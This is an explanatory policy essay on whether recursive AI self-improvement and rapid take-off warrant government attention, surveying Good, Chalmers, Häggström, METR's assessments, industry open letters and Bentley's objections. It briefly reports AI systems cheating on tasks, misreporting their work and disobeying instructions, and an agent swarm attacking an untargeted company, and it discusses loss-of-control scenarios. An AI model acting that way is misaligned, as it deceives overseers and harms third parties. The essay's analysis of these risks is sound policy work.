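# Self-improving artificial general intelligence and rapid take-off: does the speculation warrant policy attention now?

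## What runaway self-improvement means and what policymakers are asked to decide

Runaway self-improvement is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence takes over the research that produces better artificial intelligence, and improvements arrive faster than people can follow or steer them. Researchers, company heads and legislators disagree about whether it can happen and what governments should do while that remains uncertain. The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) held a workshop on such fears in 2017. The subject became a more immediate political issue in 2026, because the companies that build the most capable systems began to say they expected it soon. In September, ABC News reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that leading laboratories considered the scenario near. A month later, Perrigo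 (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described firms that warn of self-improving AI while working to build it.

### The scenario and its vocabulary

Research at an AI company runs in a cycle. Someone thinks of a better way to train a model, writes the code, tests the idea on a small scale, and decides from the results whether to use it in the next large training run. If a model could do each of these jobs as well as the staff, the company could run a great many copies of it day and night, limited by chips and electricity instead of hiring. The copies would help produce a successor. If that successor were a better researcher, it would find improvements sooner, or find ones the copies would have missed, and would then help produce its own successor.

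People still have to check the work, and they read no faster than before. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warned in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot review AI agents' work in time. In the full scenario, the gap keeps widening until a system's abilities far exceed those of any person, company or state, and nobody can still direct it, correct it or shut it down. Writers on the subject call that last condition loss of control.

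Authors define several terms in this debate differently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, not only in narrow ones such as chess. Boucher (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, a study for STOA, defines it as intelligence "in a wide range of contexts and problem spaces". The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, uses a stricter definition, under which systems must outperform humans on most tasks. Superintelligence is AI that clearly surpasses people across the whole range of intellectual abilities. Boucher's definition is looser here too, since it requires only more general intelligence than a typical human has, and many humans would meet that standard.

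Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, adds the condition that a gain counts only if it strengthens the system's capacity to make further gains. A program that adjusts its own settings a hundred times by one fixed method may become much better at its task, but it doesn't meet this condition because it gets no better at adjusting settings.

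An intelligence explosion is the special case of recursive self-improvement in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last. For example, if the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit within twenty-four months. If every round takes twelve months, the process is still recursive, but there is no explosion. If the rounds grow longer because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI keeps improving AI, but more and more slowly. Evidence that AI contributes to AI research is therefore not, on its own, evidence of an explosion.

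Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A rapid take-off lasts between a few days and a year or two, and a slow one lasts many years. The older term "singularity" tends to blur these distinctions. Boucher's glossary uses it for the moment when AI can generate still more intelligent and autonomous AI. In the body of the same study, he adds that the AI is then "breaking free from human control and embarking on a process of runaway development". This longer definition assumes a loss of control and a speed as well as the capability described in the glossary, and both assumptions would need separate arguments.

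### How much of it exists in late 2026

Much confusion comes from treating three arrangements as one. The most familiar is AI-assisted programming, in which a person decides what a piece of software should do and an AI system writes much or all of it. This is routine. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, claims that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by this spring. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a critical essay, repeats the figure. But it doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, since a system can write all of the code without choosing any of the research questions.

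In directed AI research, people choose the question and judge the answer, while AI systems plan and run a growing share of the work in between. This exists in part, and the best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees for the assessment. According to The Indian Express's summary, human researchers remain in control, and much of the speed-up comes from researchers using the models as assistants. METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

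Autonomous self-improvement would mean that an AI system decides what to try, trains its successor and hands the work on to it without human involvement. No one has publicly demonstrated this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, according to METR, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Wen reaches a compatible conclusion from published experiments. Systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change, but the studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

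Outsiders cannot check for themselves how far directed research has gone, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information from METR's report and took out more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The line between directed and autonomous research is also unclear. A company may formally keep a person in the loop who simply approves everything. Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, told Cybernews that "there's no single point" at which the change happens, only more and more places where computers generate all the code. A law that forbade AI research "without human involvement" would therefore have to define involvement.

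Salvaggio raises a related difficulty about the "self" in self-improvement. The phrase suggests one program rewriting itself, but METR studied a company with staff, data centres, money and a succession of separate models, and the company as a whole has been getting quicker. The scenario depends on whether the models could continue the work without the staff, which is a separate question.

### Where the idea and the word "god-like" come from

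The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that scholars date to 1965 or 1966. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wanted the machine built, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. He thought it more likely than not that it would exist by the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument but was less optimistic. He held that such a machine would not serve as a human tool, that confining it was impractical, and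 that a ban would only ensure that someone else built it first. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that is now close to ending. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", as Salvaggio notes. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the standard book on the subject, which describes fast, moderate and slow versions of the take-off.

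Much of the press coverage instead uses "god-like", a label from journalists and critics that has no technical definition. The comparison itself is older. Vinge imagined a universe filled with "benevolent gods" if people could make superhuman machines obey, wrote elsewhere in the same paper of "godlike slaves", and closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension. The current usage owes much to Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, who wrote an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023 urging companies to slow the race towards AGI. He argued that a three-letter acronym did not capture the enormity of AGI, so "I will refer to it as what it is: God-like AI" (quoted in the blog Prophecy Update, 2023). Longreads (2023) highlighted his warning that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". Within days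 the technology press went further, with Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* describing Hogarth as expecting machines to advance "to the degree of divinity".

Sceptics also use the religious vocabulary, but for the opposite purpose. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi assigns believers in the intelligence explosion to a "Church of Singularitarians" and their opponents to a rival church of "AItheists".

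The label "God-like AI" misleads in two ways. Hogarth applied it to AGI but described a superintelligent computer that develops autonomously and can transform the world around it, which skips the take-off from one to the other, the most disputed step. The label also suggests unlimited power, while the argument about control requires only that a system outmatch the particular people and institutions trying to supervise it.

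### Four questions and four kinds of attention

The scenario raises four questions for legislators. Can AI systems take over AI research and keep improving their successors? How fast would that happen? Would people lose control of the resulting systems? What should governments do now, while nobody can answer the first three questions with confidence?

How fast a take-off would be and whether people would keep control of it are partly separate questions. Someone can expect a slow take-off and still think people will lose control, because they gradually get used to approving what they no longer understand. Someone else can expect a rapid take-off that a company or a state controls throughout, and worry about what its owners would do with it. Speed matters to lawmakers chiefly because lawmaking is slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. During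 a twenty-year take-off, a parliament could watch the evidence, pass a law and then correct it, but during a one-year take-off it would have to rely on the rules already in force. Deciding whether to act now also requires a judgement about how much precaution a possible catastrophe deserves, which no experiment on language models will supply.

Three positions dominate the dispute. The first is that the scenario is likely enough, or would be bad enough, to deserve government attention before anyone has proved it. The second is that it will not happen; Floridi, for example, calls true AI "utterly implausible". The third is that attention to the scenario does harm, because it draws effort away from the damage existing systems cause and makes their developers seem more important, which helps them raise money. Floridi partly shares this view too, since he wants people to stop worrying about science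 fiction and turn to AI's actual challenges. But the second and third positions are independent, because a person can think runaway improvement is quite possible and still believe that talking about it makes policy worse.

"Attention" is also too broad a term for what is in dispute. In its mildest sense, it means study. Boucher thought AGI would probably remain speculative for many years, but still concluded that "many potential AI development paths should be examined today". That would require a parliament to do some reading and provide a modest budget.

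Monitoring requires more, because somebody has to obtain facts that companies would rather keep private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of what monitoring can reveal. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Companies also assess their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) treats self-improvement as a tracked category of capability, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. In the passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in that category, the first model with this rating that it has released to outside users. In both cases the company decided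 what outsiders could see.

Binding rules would take away some of that discretion, and people who disagree about the danger sometimes agree on such rules. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls the current debate about recursive self-improvement "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified" and opposes policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a danger. The author also supports laws worldwide to keep humans in practical control of AI development, which is close to what many people alarmed about self-improvement want.

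The strongest measure policymakers are asked to consider is a halt, and a slowdown is a weaker version. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz, who thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and lists stopping the laboratories as one option. Temporary halts have happened. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI chose when to begin and end that pause, but a government that ordered a halt would have to set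 those terms by law and enforce them against competitors at home and abroad.

People can support a halt to AI development without believing that runaway self-improvement will happen. When an open letter in 2023 called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, the environmental writer Bill McKibben welcomed the idea of shutting the technology down. He argued in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* that human beings are good enough as they are and can solve their problems without a new form of intelligence, an argument that does not depend on machines ever improving themselves.

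## The case for taking the scenario seriously now

People who want governments to act now on runaway self-improvement need to show only that it could happen, that nobody can safely assume it is far off, and that preparations begun after it starts would come too late. The argument that it could happen is about sixty years old, while most of the evidence that it might be near comes from the last two years.

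### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

Good's reasoning takes up only a few sentences of his paper, and it breaks down into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
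4. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Floridi opens *Should we be afraid of AI?* with Good's definition, though he rejects Good's conclusion. Few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect, but Good's argument has a gap between better design and an explosion. A machine could design better than any engineer and still fail to improve on itself, or improve by less each time. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not argue for any particular rate of improvement.

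The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one above it, and "AI++" for a superintelligence, by which he meant something at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
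2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers's time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a take-off lasting thirty years would fit his claim. "Defeaters" are anything that might stop capable systems from using their abilities, including wars, a loss of interest in continuing, and deliberate prevention, so a law that halted the process would not refute him.

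The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, which assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, and every successor does the same. After twenty-five generations the latest machine is almost eleven times as capable as the first, and the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), every machine still designs a better one, but capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, so the sequence never reaches superintelligence.

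Both calculations assume that intelligence has a scale on which "10% more" means something. Chalmers saw this problem and restated the argument for any capacity that helps a system create systems with more of that capacity, provided that other abilities people care about rise with it. Economists now try to estimate from data whether the gains keep pace in AI research. Their models give different results, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the most extreme kind of growth harder to reach than recent models suggest.

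### Häggström's argument to the European Parliament

Good's and Chalmers's arguments both assume that intelligence can exceed the human level. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, defended that assumption at the STOA workshop on 19 October 2017. The psychologist Steven Pinker opened the workshop with a lecture on why human life has been improving, and four speakers then discussed whether optimism about AI is rational (STOA, 2018). Häggström turned his preparations into an essay, *Remarks on artificial intelligence and rational optimism*, and reproduced its introduction in *Three papers on AI futurology* (2017). The Parliament published the essay with those of the other speakers in *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018).

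Häggström argues from evolution that some possible arrangements of matter are probably more intelligent than the human brain. Natural selection reached the brain, one of a vast number of possible arrangements, while favouring survival and reproduction, in an animal with limited food and a skull that had to pass through a birth canal. It is unlikely to have found the most intelligent arrangement possible, and a computer could probably do whatever the better ones do. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reduces the case to two assumptions: that humans are nowhere near the ceiling of attainable intelligence, and that thinking is information processing, which does not need a biological brain. Someone who rejects the second can still resist the conclusion. Häggström answers that arguments that current AI lacks "real" intelligence can usually be adapted to show that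 people lack it too.

Häggström therefore called it dogma to be certain that superintelligence is impossible. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist on the same panel, came close to that certainty in *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018), the Spanish edition of the collection, where he ruled out runaway AI altogether. But Häggström's argument that a better arrangement exists does not show that anyone can find it, or that AI systems would find it quickly.

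Häggström did not claim to know when self-improving general AI would arrive, but he adopted a point from the AI-risk researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that an uncertain date isn't necessarily a distant one. Good's failed forecast is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including claims that nothing will happen for a century. A parliament that waits for experts to agree on a date could therefore start very late. The uncertainty doesn't make an early date likely, though, and in 2017 Häggström had little evidence for one.

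In 2017, Häggström treated optimism and pessimism alike as distortions of the evidence. The only optimism he accepted was the working assumption that a good future may depend on what people do today. He still held this view in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (Häggström, 2024), but also asked which mistake would be worse, since too much optimism could lead decision-makers to press on with unsafe technology and too much pessimism could make researchers and the public give up.

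Häggström had also changed his mind about Yudkowsky, who announced in 2022 that he saw little hope of humanity surviving advanced AI. Häggström had wondered whether such a prominent figure should show more humility, since his pessimism might demoralise the people working on the problem. His view changed because of a chart by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, which shows how hard AI alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) might be, from trivial to impossible. If nobody knows how hard alignment is, an expert who believes it is near the hard end of that range should say so, because false reassurance could lead a developer to release something dangerous.

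Häggström's distinction between two kinds of pessimism matters more for legislators. A person can doubt that researchers will solve alignment, or doubt that companies and states will ever agree to hold back from building a dangerous system. What people believe about alignment has little effect on how hard it is, but an agreement to hold back depends on each party trusting the others to keep it, so the belief that rivals will race can itself cause a race. Häggström criticised Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, on this ground. Aschenbrenner had urged the United States to race towards AGI, hopeful about alignment and certain that China would not hold back. Häggström admitted that he had little evidence about China's intentions either way, but he objected to Aschenbrenner's certainty.

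By August 2025 Häggström had become firmer about timing. He wrote that many experts now expected superintelligence in less than ten years, though he considered its date much more open to reasonable debate than its possibility. He also acknowledged that the intelligence explosion had long been a very idealised notion, which researchers had only recently begun to ground in observation.

### From thought experiment to observed automation

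The fullest statement of that newer case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern neural-network research, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI systems are on course to automate most AI research and development within a few years, possibly all of it, and that this automation, if it happens, could compress years of progress into months or less.

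Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also cite a separate project in which an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and that GPT-6 cannot solve some research debugging problems that experienced people at OpenAI can. People still set the research questions, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that this work amounts to an intelligence explosion.

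The analysis focuses on software because it allows the quickest feedback. A company that wants better chips has to wait years for factories, but it can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. The estimate of how much labour this could add starts with the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a developer's chips can generate. OpenAI can produce roughly ten trillion a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the analysis treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The analysis allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

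The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that all of OpenAI's capacity would go to research, with none left for paying customers. The authors consider four sources of friction: millions of artificial researchers would need chips to test their ideas, new ideas are getting harder to find, some tasks resist automation, and some work takes time, such as training runs of three months or more. They think progress could overcome all four, but call the evidence mixed. They concede that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow in this way.

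The paper's urgency comes from two extrapolations. The first extends METR's measurements, which show that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 systems could carry out research projects that take a person several months, though Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative. The second concerns what would happen after full automation. Progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the returns to research effort stayed at the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data and no other bottleneck appeared. Those conditions are demanding. The estimates come from three fields of AI research, and for two of them the range of uncertainty includes values at which progress would fade instead. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains so far have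 not reached the threshold for an explosion, although they believe newer systems are getting close.

A reader can doubt both extrapolations and still accept what Chan and colleagues recommend, because most of it is preparation. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, and placing independent auditors inside some companies. They also propose tools for pausing particular research workloads, and emergency plans. Governments would build these in advance and activate them as evidence arrived. They would start early because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, whereas the events they are meant for might last months. The research group Forethought extends this reasoning beyond AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI replaced human research labour, it argues, decades of scientific and technological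 development could happen in years or months, and governments would face many challenges besides an AI takeover.

### What the developers ask for

Employees of the leading companies had made a narrower request in July. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,171 signatures on 29 July and soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories, who came from rival companies, included Pachocki, Amodei, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

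The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presented the letter as a plea to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed this difference in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and thought it let people sign who did not think it was time for a slowdown. The breadth of support is therefore good evidence that many insiders expect AI research to speed up, but weaker evidence that they want it slower today.

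According to the letter, the signatories turned to government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, hoped that the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

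In September Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second is a July incident in which, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was not among their targets. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this forecast in the essay's opening argument.

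Amodei now thinks a slowdown would be useful, but he argues that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models can, and that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Amodei also wants companies to agree on standards without waiting for legislation because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

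On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a general pacing of the most advanced AI, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei's own company is pursuing the early stages of recursive self-improvement, and he wants the law to prevent the full version.

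### Whether the warnings serve the companies

An obvious objection is that a company that describes its product as powerful enough to endanger the world is also advertising it. Anthropic published Amodei's first essay while preparing to sell shares to the public. The technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions readers who took the essay for a marketing ploy for the share sale, though he took Amodei at his word. Regulation could also help large companies protect their position by raising the cost of entering the field, as the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) observed in its report on the employees' letter. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. He also promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time without putting them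 at a commercial disadvantage, which a suspicious reader could take as support for the charge.

The usual reply is that people with no AI products to sell give the same warning. Häggström made his case to the Parliament as a university statistician, four years before Anthropic existed. The September paper has 22 authors, of whom four list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and most of the others work at universities or research institutes. Hinton left Google in 2023, and he does not appear to expect the fastest version of events. According to an interview article in Fortune (2026), he thought the gap between AI and Albert Einstein would close "maybe not in the next few years" but within twenty. His support for preparing now evidently does not depend on believing that superintelligence is imminent.

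Some independent critics find the companies too relaxed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after Amodei's second essay, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Commercial interest does not explain this position well, since Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an agreement with Beijing.

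However, some of the academics also have ties to companies. The economist Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic on the September paper. Dawn Song lists only the University of California, Berkeley, but Business Standard identifies her as Meta's vice-president of AI research. Paul Christiano, who had long expected a fairly gradual take-off, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gave this warning while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

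The reply also addresses only motive. University researchers can judge the argument for themselves, but much of the evidence that automation is accelerating comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the relevant data exist only inside the companies, and their first request to governments is for access to those data. People who suspect the companies of exaggerating have as much reason to want that access as people who believe them.

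## The case that runaway self-improvement will not happen

People who deny that runaway self-improvement can happen argue from the mathematics of computation, the way brains evolved and the history of science, so they do not need the companies' data. If one of these arguments succeeded, it would show that runaway self-improvement is impossible, and legislators would not need to plan for it.

Bentley, of University College London, made the boldest claim of this kind at the STOA workshop. The European Parliament (2017) summarised it as the view that AI does not and never will have the general intelligence needed to seriously threaten humanity. (Pinker also dismissed the danger, but his doubts concerned what a superintelligence would want.) According to Häggström, Bentley relied on experience. Every new algorithm he knew of solved one particular problem, improved quickly at first and then levelled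 off. The next problem took another algorithm and more hard work. In a 2018 collection with colleagues, he turned this experience into three "laws" of artificial intelligence, which he described as decades of research simplified for lay readers.

### Intelligence grows only under pressure

Bentley's first law is that challenge produces intelligence. He took it from research on artificial life, in which simulated organisms evolve, and from nature, where most organisms solve their problems without a brain. Intelligence takes a great deal of effort to develop, so it grows only when challenges are urgent, varied and unpredictable, and when a creature's future depends on meeting them. Bentley gave the example of the software that police use to read number plates. Even if an engineer added a routine that let the program modify itself, the program would never become more intelligent, because reading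 number plates requires nothing more. He concluded that AI would become only as intelligent as people pushed it to be, and that runaway self-improvement would not happen.

He was right about the number-plate reader, but few people worry about that sort of program. In Good's scenario, people deliberately set machines to design better machines. That is a hard and varied challenge, and competition between companies supplies the pressure.

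People don't have to invent every new challenge, either. In the same week as the workshop, Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the difficulty rose with its ability. Within three days of training, it had surpassed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

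The rules of Go determine who has won, but AI research has no comparable way to judge success. A system can measure whether a new model scores higher on a test, but the test may be a poor guide to whether the model is a better researcher. Bentley's law therefore still sets a condition on self-improvement, which needs a steady supply of hard problems whose answers a person or a program can check. Programming and mathematics offer many such problems, but choosing what to research offers far fewer.

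### The right structure, and three theorems

The second law is that intelligence requires the right structure. Bentley was responding to people who judge intelligence by the number of neurons. A human brain has about a hundred billion, but a machine with a trillion simulated neurons would not be cleverer just because it had more of them. Seeing, moving and remembering each need a different structure, and a new problem may need one that nobody has built before, which engineers then have to add without disturbing the others. Bentley cited three theorems to explain why this work has no shortcut.

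The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996 and extended with William Macready in 1997, state that no method outperforms all others across all possible problems. Bentley inferred that every new problem needs its own algorithm. In Wolpert's version for machine learning, a program is given some examples labelled "yes" or "no" and has to predict the labels of unseen examples. If every possible labelling of the unseen examples is equally likely, each one is as likely to be "yes" as "no", whatever the seen examples show. Every method then scores 50% on average, even one that always predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

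The proof is correct, but it gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of those worlds are random noise. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested how far real data differ from noise by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce a dataset. Random data have no program much shorter than themselves, but the real datasets in the study compressed well. The researchers also gave networks designed to recognise images tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks still predicted unseen cases well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. One method can do well in unrelated fields because data in those fields all tend to follow simple patterns.

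The theorem also applies to people, so a human brain would score 50% too when averaged over every possible world. A participant in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* pointed out that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform humans in this universe, however badly it performed in a random one.

Bentley's other two theorems concern what anyone can know in advance about a program. Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. He reasoned that if such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what the method predicted. Engineers can still prove that a particular program will stop, and they often do.

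The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) notes that Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises Turing's result. The theorem covers almost any question about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. Bentley took it to mean that a self-modifying AI could never know, without practical tests, that a modification worked in all cases.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that proposes changes to itself and an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each one. They prove that no checker that always reaches a verdict can accept every change that improves the system and reject every change that does not. For any such checker, there is a possible change that consults the checker and then does the opposite, so that it fails to improve the system if accepted but would improve it if rejected. Adding randomness to the checker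 or hiding its code still does not guarantee correct verdicts.

Each requirement can be met on its own. A checker that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. A more useful checker accepts only changes that come with a mathematical proof of improvement, as in the "Gödel machine" that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. If its proof system is sound, it accepts no bad changes, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The theorems do not cover a checker that consults a person.

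None of this prevents improvement by trial and error. Moser and colleagues state that their results do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur. Another theoretical paper, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the formal limits constrain recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". AI companies test a new model and keep it if the results are good enough, without proving that it is better in every case. Bentley's reading of Rice allows for this, because he ruled out only certainty without practical tests.

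If the theorems ruled out self-improvement, they would have ruled out human intelligence too. Brains evolved without any proof that a mutation was an improvement in all circumstances, because the animals that coped left more descendants. Scientists likewise improve their instruments and methods without proof that each change always helps. Häggström argues more briefly, in his own essay for the collection, that the human brain already runs something like a general problem-solving algorithm, so such algorithms exist, and Bentley would have to be certain that nobody will ever find another. Bentley could fairly answer that evolution took billions of years and countless brains, but that concerns the time and resources needed and doesn't rule out self-improvement.

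### One method for many tasks

Bentley also wrote in 2018 that no AI, deep learning included, could use the same method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, run a robot along a busy street, wash dishes and plan a company's investments. This was a reasonable description of AI at the time, but later developments have counted against his explanation, which was that each problem needs a structure designed for it.

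Four months before the workshop, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design originally meant for translation. It also proved suited to speech, images and computer code, and Goldblum and colleagues describe how such general designs replaced specialised programs in one field after another. A general-purpose model in 2026 can hold a spoken conversation, work through an unfamiliar video game and draft an investment plan. The physical tasks on Bentley's list still support his argument better than these do. Engineers use transformers in cars and robots too, but usually in separate systems with their own sensors and training, and no company has publicly shown one model that does everything he listed.

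Part of Bentley's law still holds for neural networks, since a trained model probably uses different internal structures for different tasks, as a brain does. Bentley did not foresee how far training could produce those structures without an engineer designing each one. But the transformer was itself a new structure, so his warning that more resources alone are not enough still has some force.

The comparison with brains also has limits. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs that constrain human thinking need not constrain a machine.

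### The cost of testing

Bentley's third law, that intelligence requires exhaustive testing, has lasted best. He imagines an AI that sorts objects into two classes by colour alone and recognises ten colours, so it can meet at most ten kinds of object. If it also recognises ten shades, there are 10 × 10 = 100 kinds. Every further feature with ten values multiplies the total by ten, so a hundred features give 10^100 kinds, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the AI is driving a car and the two classes are "road" and "obstacle", it needs to be tested to make sure it sorts them correctly.

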